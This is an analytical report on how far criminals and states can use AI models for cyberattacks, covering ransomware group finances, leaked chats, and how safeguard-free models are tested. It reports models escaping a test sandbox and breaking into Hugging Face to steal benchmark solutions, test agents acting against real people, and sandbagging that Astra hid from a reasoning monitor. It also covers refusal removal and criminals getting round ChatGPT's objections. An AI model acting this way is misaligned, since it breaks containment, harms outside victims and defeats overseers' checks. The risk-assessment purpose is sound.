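Hosted models are now cheap enough that money hardly limits what a criminal can try with them. RAND's amateur, with a budget of $1,000, could pay for 21 range runs on GLM-5.2 or about 840 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cost still limits criminals who want to run the largest models privately. A lone attacker would spend twice that budget for a day on a server that can hold K3, and most of it for a day on one that can hold a model such as GLM-5.3.

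Hosts that check payment cards or identity documents will stop some beginners, but the resellers who supply Claude in China already get around such checks with false identities and stolen cards. The same methods would presumably work at a less careful host. A company that charges by the token receives each request in readable form and can search it for signs of an attack, but one that only rents out chips normally sees just the payment details, the network connections and how busy the chips are. It is therefore less likely to notice misuse unless a victim complains.

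Criminals can avoid the cost altogether by stealing computing power. A criminal who takes over a company's cloud account could try to rent chips in the company's name. The $82,000 that the startup lost through a stolen key would rent eight B300s for 40 days. Hijacking a machine that can run K3 is harder than hijacking one that can run a small model, because a server with eight B300s is expensive and its owner is likely to notice unexpected activity. Gemma can run on a single graphics card in a poorly monitored office computer.

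Setting up a model takes less skill than it used to. In *Kimi K3*, Vast.ai advertises ready-made templates that start the model on rented chips, so the customer doesn't have to work out the configuration alone. Agent software such as Hermes Agent and PentAGI is free. But the user still has to connect the model to its tools, get it into a target's network and notice when it is wasting money on an approach that won't work. AISI's testers started the models inside the network, and Anthropic's researcher knew which Chrome flaw to attack and how to tell whether the exploit worked.

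A lone criminal is therefore usually limited more by skill than by the price of tokens, though stronger models will probably need less supervision. Before asking for a ransom, a more experienced operator than JadePuffer's would probably have noticed that the encryption key had not been saved.

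## Well-funded ransomware groups as a middle tier

A ransomware group can hire people with skills that a lone criminal lacks, and it can rent servers. The largest groups take in tens of millions of dollars a year, which is far more than the budget for a single operation at RAND's OC3 level and far less than a major state can spend. Leaked records covering some of the groups' spending show that very little of it went to AI.

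### Who does what

Most large groups sell ransomware as a service. A core team writes the file-encrypting program and runs the websites where the group publishes stolen data. Affiliates break into companies and run the program in return for most of the ransom. Some buy access from brokers who have already broken into a company's network. A negotiator, who may work for the group or the victim, then settles the ransom.

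The Gentlemen is a Russian-speaking ransomware group that appeared in mid-2025. In May 2026, somebody leaked part of its internal chats. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) counts nine active accounts in them. The administrator, known as zeta88, built the ransomware, assigned targets to teams of two or three, paid people and took part in some of the attacks. One member looked for exposed network devices, and another sorted stolen passwords. Even with so few accounts, the group and its affiliates publicly claimed 328 victims between January and mid-May, about 10 percent of the world total, according to KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026).

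Conti, which was at its height in 2021, was more like an ordinary company. A Ukrainian researcher leaked its chats in early 2022, and the security company Secureworks found 81 people on the payroll at an average of $1,800 a month, according to Packet Storm's *This is how much the average Conti hacking group member earns*. Krebs on Security (2022) reports that Conti paid its staff twice a month and staggered their five-day weeks so somebody was always on duty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conti Group Spent $6m on Salaries, Tools and Services in a Year* describes three teams, each with its own developers, testers and reverse engineers.

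According to Threatpost, that $6 million covered 13 months. If the payroll stayed the same size throughout, basic salaries came to about $1.9 million, and the other two-thirds went on bonuses, tools and services.

*Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025) reports that Black Basta, which grew out of Conti, extorted more than $100 million. About 200,000 of the group's messages leaked in February 2025. According to Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks*, they show that the group had two offices in Moscow, spent around $2,000 a week on food there, and gave its main programmer 10 percent of each ransom. The group rented one malicious program for $4,000 a month. The seller of another offered a year's exclusive use for $1 million, but the group preferred an ordinary rental. Black Basta's managers were therefore used to considering technology purchases as large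 as a private AI server.

### What the groups earn

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025. That was 8 percent less than the year before, although claimed attacks rose by half, according to its report *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*. Chainalysis expects the total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments. Only 28 percent of victims paid, the lowest share on record, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

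Estimates of the typical ransom payment vary widely. Chainalysis put the median at $59,565, while a 2026 Sophos survey put it at $769,000. The survey probably includes fewer of the small payments that show up on a blockchain. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, received reports of $2.1 billion in payments across 4,194 incidents from 2022 to 2024, an average of about $500,000.

A few groups take a large share of this money. Akira had collected about $244 million by late September 2025, according to an advisory on the FBI's IC3 website, and took roughly 30 months to do so. The older group Clop has extorted more than $500 million since 2021, according to SC Media.

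### A worked budget

Akira's income suggests how much a large group could spend on AI. It took in $244.17 million over 30 months, or $97.7 million a year. Akira's split with its affiliates is not public, but Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) gives 80 percent for affiliates and 20 percent for the core team as the industry norm. At that rate, the core team would keep $19.5 million a year. If it set aside 5 percent for AI, it would have about $977,000, close to the $1 million that RAND allows an OC3 group for one operation.

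The table uses typical chip rents from mid-November 2026, the price of hosted GLM-5.2 in AISI's July tests, and an average price for access to a company, which The Record quotes from the security firm Darkweb IQ. The engineer's salary is an assumption, set at more than five times Conti's average.

| Item | Price | What the whole fund would buy | Mixed plan for one year | Cost of the mixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
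| Eight H200 chips, to run GLM-5.3 | $885 a day | 36 months | 12 months | $323,000 |
| Eight B300 chips, for fine-tuning | $2,040 a day | 16 months | 7 weeks | $100,000 |
| Hosted attack runs of 100 million tokens | $46 each | 21,000 runs | 1,000 runs | $46,000 |
| Engineers | $10,000 a month | 98 months of work | Two engineers | $240,000 |
| Access to companies | $439 each | 2,200 companies | 500 companies | $219,500 |

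The mixed plan costs about $929,000, which leaves nearly $50,000 for everything else. But at the higher H200 rent of late November, the first server alone would cost $482,000, and the group would have to give up about half of the purchased access.

Seven weeks on eight chips is about 9,400 hours of processor time, more than four times what Anthropic used to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. The group could download a copy with the refusals already removed for free and use all of that time to train the model on the group's own methods. Black Basta, for example, spent two years on Breaker, a private program for controlling machines it had broken into. A group could train a model on the manual for such a program and on records of past intrusions.

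The gain might be modest, because a model can also read a manual while it works. Eight B300s don't have enough memory to retrain all of GLM-5.3's weights by standard methods, so the engineers would probably train a small set of added weights. Two engineers also couldn't build nearly as many practice environments as Z.ai built for GLM-5.3. The resulting model would probably use the group's tools fluently but be little better than the public version at finding new flaws.

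The 500 footholds would also vary in quality. Darkweb IQ says the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026 because of an oversupply of cheap, hard-to-use access. Access to a large company presumably costs much more.

A group's total income is also more than any one member can invest. The Gentlemen's affiliates keep 90 percent of each ransom, so when one victim paid $190,000, zeta88's standard share would have been $19,000, enough to rent eight H200s for three weeks. The affiliates' $171,000 would rent them for more than six months, but several people often split that share, and any of them can leave for a competing group.

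### What the money can and cannot buy

RAND's OC2 professional, with $10,000 for an operation, could rent the H200 server for 11 days. A large group can keep it running all year and pay people to maintain it. The group can probably recruit those people, too. Conti's recruiters spent thousands of dollars a month on subscriptions to job sites, according to a second Krebs on Security (2022) article, and many employees didn't know they were working for criminals. A group might recruit a machine learning engineer the same way, by posing as a security company.

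Even well-funded ransomware groups can't train a frontier model. Akira collected only slightly more in ransoms over 30 months than the nearly $200 million Google reportedly spent training Gemini Ultra, and frontier training runs have grown since then. A group would also need thousands of chips in one place, which is hard to arrange without a supplier asking who the customer is.

A ransomware syndicate doesn't have enough people, time or legal protection to steal a closed frontier model's weights through a long intrusion, though a bribed employee might help with part of the theft. It also has no realistic way to get a government version of the model, but it could set up a front company to apply for a vetted commercial account.

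Well-funded groups can also lose control of their secrets. Outsiders, including other criminals, have read the internal chats of Conti, Black Basta and The Gentlemen. KELA found members of The Gentlemen studying Black Basta's leaked messages to improve their phishing. Black Basta's leader wanted to base a new ransomware program on Conti's source code. A model that one group paid to fine-tune could leak in the same way and reach lone criminals who couldn't afford to fine-tune it themselves.

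### What leaks show about AI use

Black Basta used ChatGPT for small jobs in 2023 and 2024. One member logged in to an employee's computer while the employee was using it, had ChatGPT write an official-sounding message about a technical inspection, and reported that the employee calmed down. When security software began detecting some of the group's tools, the leader told a programmer to have ChatGPT rewrite them in another language, and to paste the code in pieces if it objected to malware. A negotiator described using OpenAI's interface to automate collecting victims' contact details.

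The leader bought ChatGPT accounts on an online marketplace and shared the passwords. Abnormal AI (2025) describes the accounts as stolen, with paid subscriptions. So the group, which had extorted over $100 million, was getting its AI in much the same way as a petty fraudster.

The Gentlemen's chats run from November 2025 to April 2026 and show wider use of AI. The administrator built a control panel in three days with AI, but warned that the user still has to understand and correct the code. Members discussed DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi for programming, and zeta88 recommended GPT and Claude for writing to victims. Metadata in the group's logo file shows that the logo was generated with ChatGPT.

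One member shared a copy of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with its refusals removed. Another suggested renting chips to search hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data with an uncensored model, but admitted not knowing how. Ransom-ISAC's timeline lists the chips as rented, although it quotes only a proposal to rent them, and Check Point Research found no sign that the group carried out the plan.

The group probably had adequate hardware. The shared Qwen model has 35 billion weights, which take up about 18 GB at four bits each, and one member already had a password-guessing machine with an RTX 5090, a home graphics card with 32 GB of memory. A lack of know-how or interest seems to have held the group back. One affiliate complained that the AI's technical advice was useless.

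Ransom-ISAC found no evidence in the chats of AI-written malware or of AI breaking into networks. But according to Krebs on Security (2026), the security company PRODAFT reported in June that the administrator was using AI to develop and maintain the ransomware and to help after a break-in. Both findings can be true because the leaked chats were incomplete and ended in April. Sophos is more cautious, saying that the chats point to possible use of DeepSeek but that it is unclear how it was used.

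The best evidence of a named group using AI during an attack comes from Anthropic, which watched suspected ShinyHunters affiliates use a stolen Claude key against several companies.

Advertisements are weaker evidence. The Gentlemen's public offer, as KELA describes it, promised affiliates a 90 percent share, control of negotiations and custom copies of the ransomware, with no mention of AI. The boldest claim in the chats, that the altered Qwen model has "absolutely no restrictions", is about refusals, not hacking ability. Axios reports that underground sellers advertise AI-powered hacking services, but these mainly show what sellers think criminals want.

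### Whether groups have a reason to invest

Ransomware groups may hold back because their existing methods already make money. Phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws earned Black Basta its $100 million. Labour is also cheap. A server with eight H200s costs about $27,000 a month, as much as 15 employees at Conti's average salary, and The Gentlemen's administrator paid freelancers only about $1,000 for a job. More attacks don't guarantee more money, since total payments fell in 2025 while claimed attacks rose by half.

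The opposing argument is that automation would let groups attack targets they don't have time for. According to Ransom-ISAC, The Gentlemen keep a list of about 14,700 network devices they have already exploited and 969 working passwords for company networks. The group may be exaggerating, but even a tenth of that list would keep nine people busy for months. An AI agent that worked through the list overnight would be useful even if it usually failed.

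Whether this justifies the $977,000 fund depends on the size of the ransoms. At Chainalysis's median payment, a core team with a 20 percent share earns about $11,900 per ransom. It would need 82 extra payments to recover the money, or about 290 extra victims if 28 percent of them pay. That is nearly as many as The Gentlemen claimed in four and a half months. At FinCEN's average of $500,000, ten payments would be enough, or about 35 victims.

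The average is the better guide to income, because a few very large ransoms can bring in much of the money. But FinCEN's figure covers only payments reported to the US government, and those may be larger than most. The investment therefore looks attractive for a group that attacks big companies and doubtful for one that relies on small ransoms.

A group doesn't have to spend the whole fund at once. It could start with a thousand hosted runs for $46,000 and rent a private server only if those runs made money. The provider would have records of the runs, and Saxe thinks such records have been a serious deterrent to attackers. Saxe expects criminals to start selling private access to open-weight models, much as they now sell malware. A core team could include a private model in the service it offers its affiliates, which might also help it compete for the best affiliates.

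### Where groups overlap with states

Some groups have a degree of state protection. Armenian media reported that a suspect wanted by the United States was detained in Yerevan in June 2024 and escaped two days later. Black Basta's leader, known as GG, sent no messages for about two weeks around that time, then told a colleague that Russian officials had arranged the escape with approval from the very top. The gap in the messages is consistent with this account, but the claim of high-level help comes from GG.

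That protection seems to have had conditions. A colleague once warned GG that the FSB, Russia's security service, was looking for GG because of an attack linked to a "friendly" country. GG answered that the group sometimes probed China but never encrypted anything there. Being close to a state can also cost a group money. Members recalled that sanctions on Conti, which had declared its support for Russia, stopped victims from paying.

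Protection of this kind doesn't appear to have given Black Basta a better model, since GG was still buying ChatGPT accounts on a marketplace.

A state contractor might get more access, because a state that assigns targets may also supply tools. The Black Basta chats include a claim that one of Conti's team leaders worked for the FSB, but they don't show the FSB sharing any technology. The operators in Changsha, some of whose work matched Chinese intelligence priorities, used ordinary Claude accounts. Investigators can't settle the question by looking at servers, because criminals and state-linked hackers now share much of their infrastructure, according to Chainalysis.

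North Korea is unusual because the state itself does the stealing. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) reports that its hackers took about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, roughly 59 percent of all the cryptocurrency stolen. That is more than twice what all the world's ransomware groups collected, and it would pay for the mixed plan two thousand times over. But North Korea cannot openly buy large numbers of advanced chips, so the money has probably not bought its hackers better models than a ransomware group can get.

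## Testing models with their safeguards removed

Outsiders cannot test an intelligence service's private model, so assessors use a substitute, usually a commercial frontier model whose developer has removed some or all of its refusals and filters. A developer can test several versions of the same model, and a low score means something different for each.

### Four versions of one model

Developers start with a pretrained base model, which only predicts how a text continues, and train it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. If they leave out the refusal training or undo it, they get a helpful-only model. The release model keeps the refusal training, and the product that customers use adds filters and monitoring.

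| Version | Refusal training | Filters | What a low score could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | None | None | The model lacks the ability, or it never tried to carry out the task |
| Helpful-only model | Little or none | Off | The model lacks the ability, the testers drew too little out of it, or they tested an early copy |
| Release model, filters off | Full | Off | Any of the reasons for a helpful-only model, or the model refused |
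| Released product | Full | On | Any of the reasons for the release model, or a filter stopped it |

A base model may contain plenty of hacking knowledge and still fail a test because it continues the text of the task instead of doing the task. Models also gain much of their skill at long attacks in later training with tools, so a base model's score is a poor guide to the finished model's ability. The score is more useful for checking whether a developer has kept certain knowledge out of the training data.

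Removing a model's refusals gives a cleaner measure of its ability, but the resulting "helpful-only" model can score lower than the ordinary one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives biology scores for both versions of Astra, which OpenAI released in September. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, ordinary Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45. Ordinary Astra probably refused little on these tasks, so removing its refusals made little difference, and the gaps may be noise.

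Two testers could get different scores from the same released product, because OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk. Newer models also refuse more. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers who compare only the released versions of successive models might therefore underestimate how fast the models' hacking ability is growing.

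A released product may score low only until somebody finds a jailbreak. The Decoder reports that AISI found one for GPT-5.5.

### Telling refusal from inability

Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the tasks in a test and solves a share *a* of those it attempts. Its score is

*s* = (1 − *r*) × *a*.

A model could score 10 percent by attempting every task and usually failing, or by refusing nine tasks in ten and solving the rest. Testers who record refusals can calculate the range in which the model would have scored without them. If the model scored *s* and refused a share *r* of the tasks, the range runs from *s*, if it would have failed every task it refused, to *s* + *r*, if it would have solved them all.

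OpenAI reports both limits for four biology tests of Astra. It counts evasive partial answers as refusals and compares the results with human experts' scores.

| Test | Score as marked | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's warning threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical know-how for creating biological threats | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
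| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changed the verdict only on the know-how test. Astra got 38 of that test's 60 questions right and refused or evaded 16. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out when it scores its own tests. Doing the same here would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, which is also above the threshold. This method assumes that the refused questions are no harder than the others, which may be wrong, since a model is most likely to refuse the most dangerous questions.

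These corrections work less well for hacking, because an agent can work on an attack for hours and then refuse a single step. If a model had a 1 percent chance of refusing on each turn, and each refusal ended the attempt, it would get through a 300-turn task only about 5 percent of the time. Counting every interrupted attempt as a success would overstate the model's ability, since many would have failed anyway. Testing a helpful-only model avoids most of this guesswork.

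OpenAI used a model with its safeguards removed for its most demanding biology tests, because it had trained its models to refuse many requests in those areas. In the cyber section of the Astra card, OpenAI doesn't say which version it tested. The choice hardly matters for ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100 percent, but it could matter for Sandbox Bench, an internal test of breaking into software like that in OpenAI's own systems. Astra succeeded on 10 of its 22 targets, up from one for Sol, and the 12 failures could include refusals.

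OpenAI thinks Astra's perfect ExploitBench score may be inflated because its training data included old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than Sol.

### What developers and governments test

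According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often run cyber tests at three points. To find a model's maximum ability, they test it before adding any safeguards, then test it again afterwards to see how much the safeguards reduce that ability. They also test as close to release as possible, in case later training has made the model more capable.

Testing without safeguards helps assess the risk from an attacker who holds the weights, while testing with them applies to someone with an ordinary account. The test without safeguards should be run late in development. If a developer makes a helpful-only copy, which refuses nothing, and then keeps training the main model, the copy may be weaker than the model customers eventually get.

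Anthropic reduced that risk with Claude Opus 4.6 by testing copies saved at various points in training, including several with broad safety training and several that were helpful-only. It also tested the final release candidate, and it ran each copy several times on agentic tasks. Taking the best result from many copies slightly overstates a model's ability, because some copies will have been lucky, but that error is tolerable when the aim is to find the model's maximum ability.

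OpenAI has run its internal hacking tests on versions of its models with reduced refusals, and with the classifiers that protect its public products switched off. These versions may still refuse some requests that a fully helpful-only model would answer.

Government testers often depend on the access a developer gives them. For their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI disabled the system-level safeguards of the closed American models to reduce refusals and measure the models' maximum ability. Switching off filters doesn't remove refusal training, so this method works best when the tasks look like legitimate research. Even without filters, GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all openly malicious requests, but it still worked on exploit benchmarks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks in the assessment, so the comparison with the American models is reasonably fair.

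### AISI's hardest range

A recent test of models without safeguards used Zero Energy, a cyber range modelled on an invented company with sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, was weakly defended and contained a deliberate route through the network, whereas Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route.

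The company's network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system for controlling accounts. It encrypts or signs internal traffic, and administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. The model starts on a machine connected to the network, without login details. It must get the scrambled form of the main administrator's password in the research section, which would let it control the Windows machines there.

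*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the headline's five hours presumably refers to an unusually quick run. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its 12th. Its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

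GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78 percent. It can therefore beat this particular network reliably. The models also did original research, forming and testing hypotheses about the hardened services and building or repairing their own tools.

The result is harder to apply to a real company. An error in a router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had switched off a set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September onwards. The range had automated security software but no people or AI systems responding to alarms. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, and none of the old equipment or careless users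 that often make a real network easier to attack.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the models' cyber safeguards as disabled, which could mean that the testers only switched off filters or that they also used versions trained to refuse less. This uncertainty matters little for the two Astra results, since both models clearly succeeded. Sol's failure is harder to interpret, because a model with its refusal training intact might decline part of an attack that it could have completed.

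Other tests of GPT-6 Astra used real software. OpenAI's experts asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, and it had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also broke through the defences of an operating system's core within 12 hours.

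Irregular found that attacks were less successful against the best-protected targets. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, compared with 34 for Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could threaten real systems, although Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one.

OpenAI nevertheless rated Astra "Critical", which it defines partly by success against hardened targets. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". The Frontier Model Forum found limited agreement among developers on what counts as good security practice, so readers learn little from the term unless the testers list the defences.

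### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a test of models with reduced refusals led to an attack on a real company. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype could build exploits in the ExploitGym benchmark, with its production classifiers off (OpenAI, 2026). The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, used it to break out, and moved across OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of solutions to the benchmark, broke into its systems using stolen login details and other previously unknown flaws, and took solutions from its production database. Both companies' security teams noticed the activity. OpenAI later deactivated the prototype, which it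 had never planned to release, and said that Astra had not taken part.

AISI had its own incident when agents acted against real people in a few test runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then resumed most testing around the end of September with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that American agencies led by CISA and the NSA published voluntary guidance in October on containing models during tests.

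Better containment can make a test less realistic, because an attacker's agent can look up documentation and download tools whenever it needs them. OpenAI ran Astra's ExploitGym tests offline but allowed web access in the browser and operating-system tests, which its experts supervised. The offline scores may understate what the model could do for an attacker. That seems acceptable after July, as long as the published results include the restriction.

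### How well such a version represents a state's model

A helpful-only model most obviously resembles stolen weights in having no working filters. Stolen weights include refusal training, but a state could remove it cheaply, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. A government version is less certain to resemble a helpful-only model, because Claude Gov refuses less than the ordinary model but may still refuse to help with some attacks.

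Tests of helpful-only models are a weaker match for the access of a state that depends on its own developers. An American helpful-only model may have abilities that no Chinese model has yet. Kimi K3, for example, trailed the best American models in July. Most estimates for the second half of 2026 put the lag for open-weight models at four to seven months. If China's leading models trail by the same amount, a Chinese equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, would be due between early January and early April 2027. The Zero Energy result would then describe what a thief or a friendly government could have had in December 2026, and what a Chinese agency without stolen weights might have a few months later. A secret Chinese model could arrive sooner, but there is no public evidence either way.

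A state also has resources that the tests leave out, and its exploits may be the most valuable. In Zero Energy, the models had to find their own way in. An intelligence service with an unpublished exploit for the company's network equipment could skip much of that work. The router error gave the models a somewhat similar head start, so it is a less serious flaw when the test is used to assess the threat from a state with such an exploit than from a gang without one.

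The gain from further training on secret material is hard to estimate. OpenAI acknowledges that its scores are a lower bound and that fine-tuning could bring out abilities its tests missed. The public examples are mixed. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score by training it further, whereas OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse on that benchmark than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessor therefore can't represent a state by adding a fixed bonus to a helpful-only score.

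Skilled operators would probably help more predictably. OpenAI didn't let its experts give Astra any ideas during the browser and operating-system tests, so that it could measure what the model could do alone. It notes that people who use AI to look for flaws normally suggest where to search and stop the model from following dead ends, and a state's hackers would do the same. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) likewise reports attacks without human help, and AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Autonomous tests can't measure this uplift directly, but a controlled trial could, by giving the same task to experts with and without the model.

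Results from Zero Energy probably also overstate what models can do against real targets, because nobody there was watching for intruders. A spy usually wants to stay in a network for months without being noticed, and Irregular's tests suggest that models are weaker at stealth. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on Irregular's short exercises in network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 94 and 85 percent. It scored 52 percent on evading detection, compared with Sol's 51. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence that models can attack real systems without being given the source code, but security teams detected that attack.

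A helpful-only test can err in either direction, depending on the state's model and task. It probably underestimates what a state can do with stolen frontier weights when it wants a new exploit, because the state can add experts and private data. It may overestimate what a state can do if it has an older model and must stay hidden in a well-monitored network.

### Quiet underperformance

A model might also answer a request but deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Removing refusals doesn't rule this out, and the result looks just like a lack of ability.

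To test whether it could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, OpenAI told models to do it. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both lowered their scores from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. OpenAI then told them to avoid detection as well. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

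These results show that Astra can hide underperformance, but they give no sign that it did so in its cyber tests. When OpenAI told the model only that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it didn't conceal what it was doing. Outside testers would find hidden underperformance even harder to spot, because they may see less of the model's reasoning. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated attacks.

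A model that deliberately underperforms can make a risk estimate too low, depending on when it does so. If it underperforms for anyone who asks for an attack, a state with the same weights will also get poor work, at least until the state trains the behaviour out. The low test score is therefore roughly right for an attacker who leaves the model unchanged. If the model underperforms only when it detects a test, the score understates what every attacker could get from it.

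Testers can look for hidden ability by training the model briefly on similar tasks. A sudden large improvement would suggest the model already had the skill, since brief training shouldn't teach it from scratch. Comparing copies from different stages of training may also help, because an unexplained drop in score would be suspicious.

High scores are easier to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra may have abilities it didn't show in Zero Energy, but it can do at least what it did there. Sol's failures were probably not deliberate, because Sol was much worse than Astra at hiding sandbagging and didn't underperform on OpenAI's programming test even when told to.

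## Matching test effort to an attacker's resources

Even with its safeguards removed, a model can get very different scores depending on how hard testers work to draw out its ability. Spending a few more dollars on computing can turn a failure into a success, and attackers can afford that too. So testers have to decide how much effort to put in and which attacker that effort represents.

### What testers can vary

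Testers can give a model more tokens, more attempts or better tools, train it further, or have a skilled person guide it. The table shows the rough cost of each at 2026 prices, and the lowest RAND level at which an attacker could realistically pay it. The costs assume that an engineer costs $10,000 a month.

| What varies | Modest version | Who can pay | Ambitious version | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
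| Token budget | Up to 50 million tokens on a short task, about $10 | OC1 | Several billion tokens on one long job, thousands of dollars | OC2 |
| Attempts | 10 range runs, $460 to $850 | OC1 | 1,000 range runs, $46,000 to $85,000 | OC3 |
| Tools and agent software | Free software such as PentAGI | OC1 | Two engineers for six months, $120,000 | OC3 |
| Fine-tuning | Removing refusals, $1,200 to $4,400 | OC2 | Seven weeks on eight chips, $100,000 | OC3 |
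| Human help | The attacker's own time | OC1 | 100 specialists for a year, up to $10 million | OC4 |

An amateur can afford a modest version of almost everything a well-funded attacker uses, and can download a model with its refusals already removed instead of paying to fine-tune one. But amateurs can't help the model much, because they can't tell a promising approach from a dead end.

Better tools can help a model attack a network even when the person using it contributes nothing to the attack. Anthropic's *cyber toolkits* describes tests of Incalmo, a toolkit that helps models attack simulated networks. The researchers told each model only about the toolkit, the scenario and the goal, and the model carried out the attack alone. The networks had no active defences, which made them easier to break into.

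Developers usually give hacking tools to a model when they want to find the upper limit of its abilities. They have no standard way of doing this, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that this makes one company's results hard to compare with another's.

### What repeated attempts buy

Suppose that each run of an attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

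1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An attacker who keeps going until a run works needs 1/*p* runs on average. If each run costs *c*, the expected cost per success is

*c* / *p*.

In the July tests by UK AISI / CAISI, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in 1 of 10 runs, and the best closed model completed it in 7 of 10. The next table applies the formulas to these two success rates. Its prices are AISI's July figures for a 100-million-token run on two other models, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative.

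| | 1 success in 10, $46 a run | 7 successes in 10, $85 a run |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per success | $460 | $121 |
| Runs needed for a 90% chance | 22 | 2 |
| Money needed for those runs | $1,012 | $170 |

The weaker model costs about half as much per run as the stronger one, but nearly four times as much per success. It would have to cost one-seventh as much per run as the stronger model to cost the same per success.

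RAND's amateur has $1,000, almost enough to pay for all 22 runs. The average cost would be about $415, because the attacker stops after the first success. But an attacker who needs a 90 percent chance of success needs enough money for all 22 runs in case the early ones fail.

Ten runs are too few to measure *p* well. K3's true success rate is so uncertain that an attacker might need anywhere from 4 to more than 900 runs for a 90 percent chance of success. For the best closed model, the range is 1 to 6 runs. An assessor can therefore be fairly confident that the closed model would beat this network within a few runs, but can't say much about how many K3 would need.

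### When the formulas fail

The first formula applies only if every run starts from the same position. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Princeton University, distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset from those where earlier attempts affect later ones. Someone trying to crack a stolen password file can start again as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures, and a website may block the attacker's IP address.

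Suppose that a failed run alerts the target with probability *d*, and that an alert ends the attack for good. An attacker with unlimited money then succeeds eventually with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*).

| Chance that a failed run raises a fatal alarm | Eventual success at *p* = 10% | Eventual success at *p* = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 36% | 92% |
| 50% | 18% | 82% |
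| 100% | 10% | 70% |

Even a modest chance of detection removes most of the weaker model's gains from repeated attempts. The Last Ones has no defenders, so its results can't be used to estimate *d*. The lower rows are probably more realistic for a spy who has to get into one particular ministry.

A ransomware gang that moves on to another company after an alarm needs access to that company's network. If the gang has to buy new access for every run at the average price of $439, the expected cost per success rises to $4,850 with the weaker model and $749 with the stronger one. Most of that cost is for access, so a cheap but unreliable model saves the gang very little.

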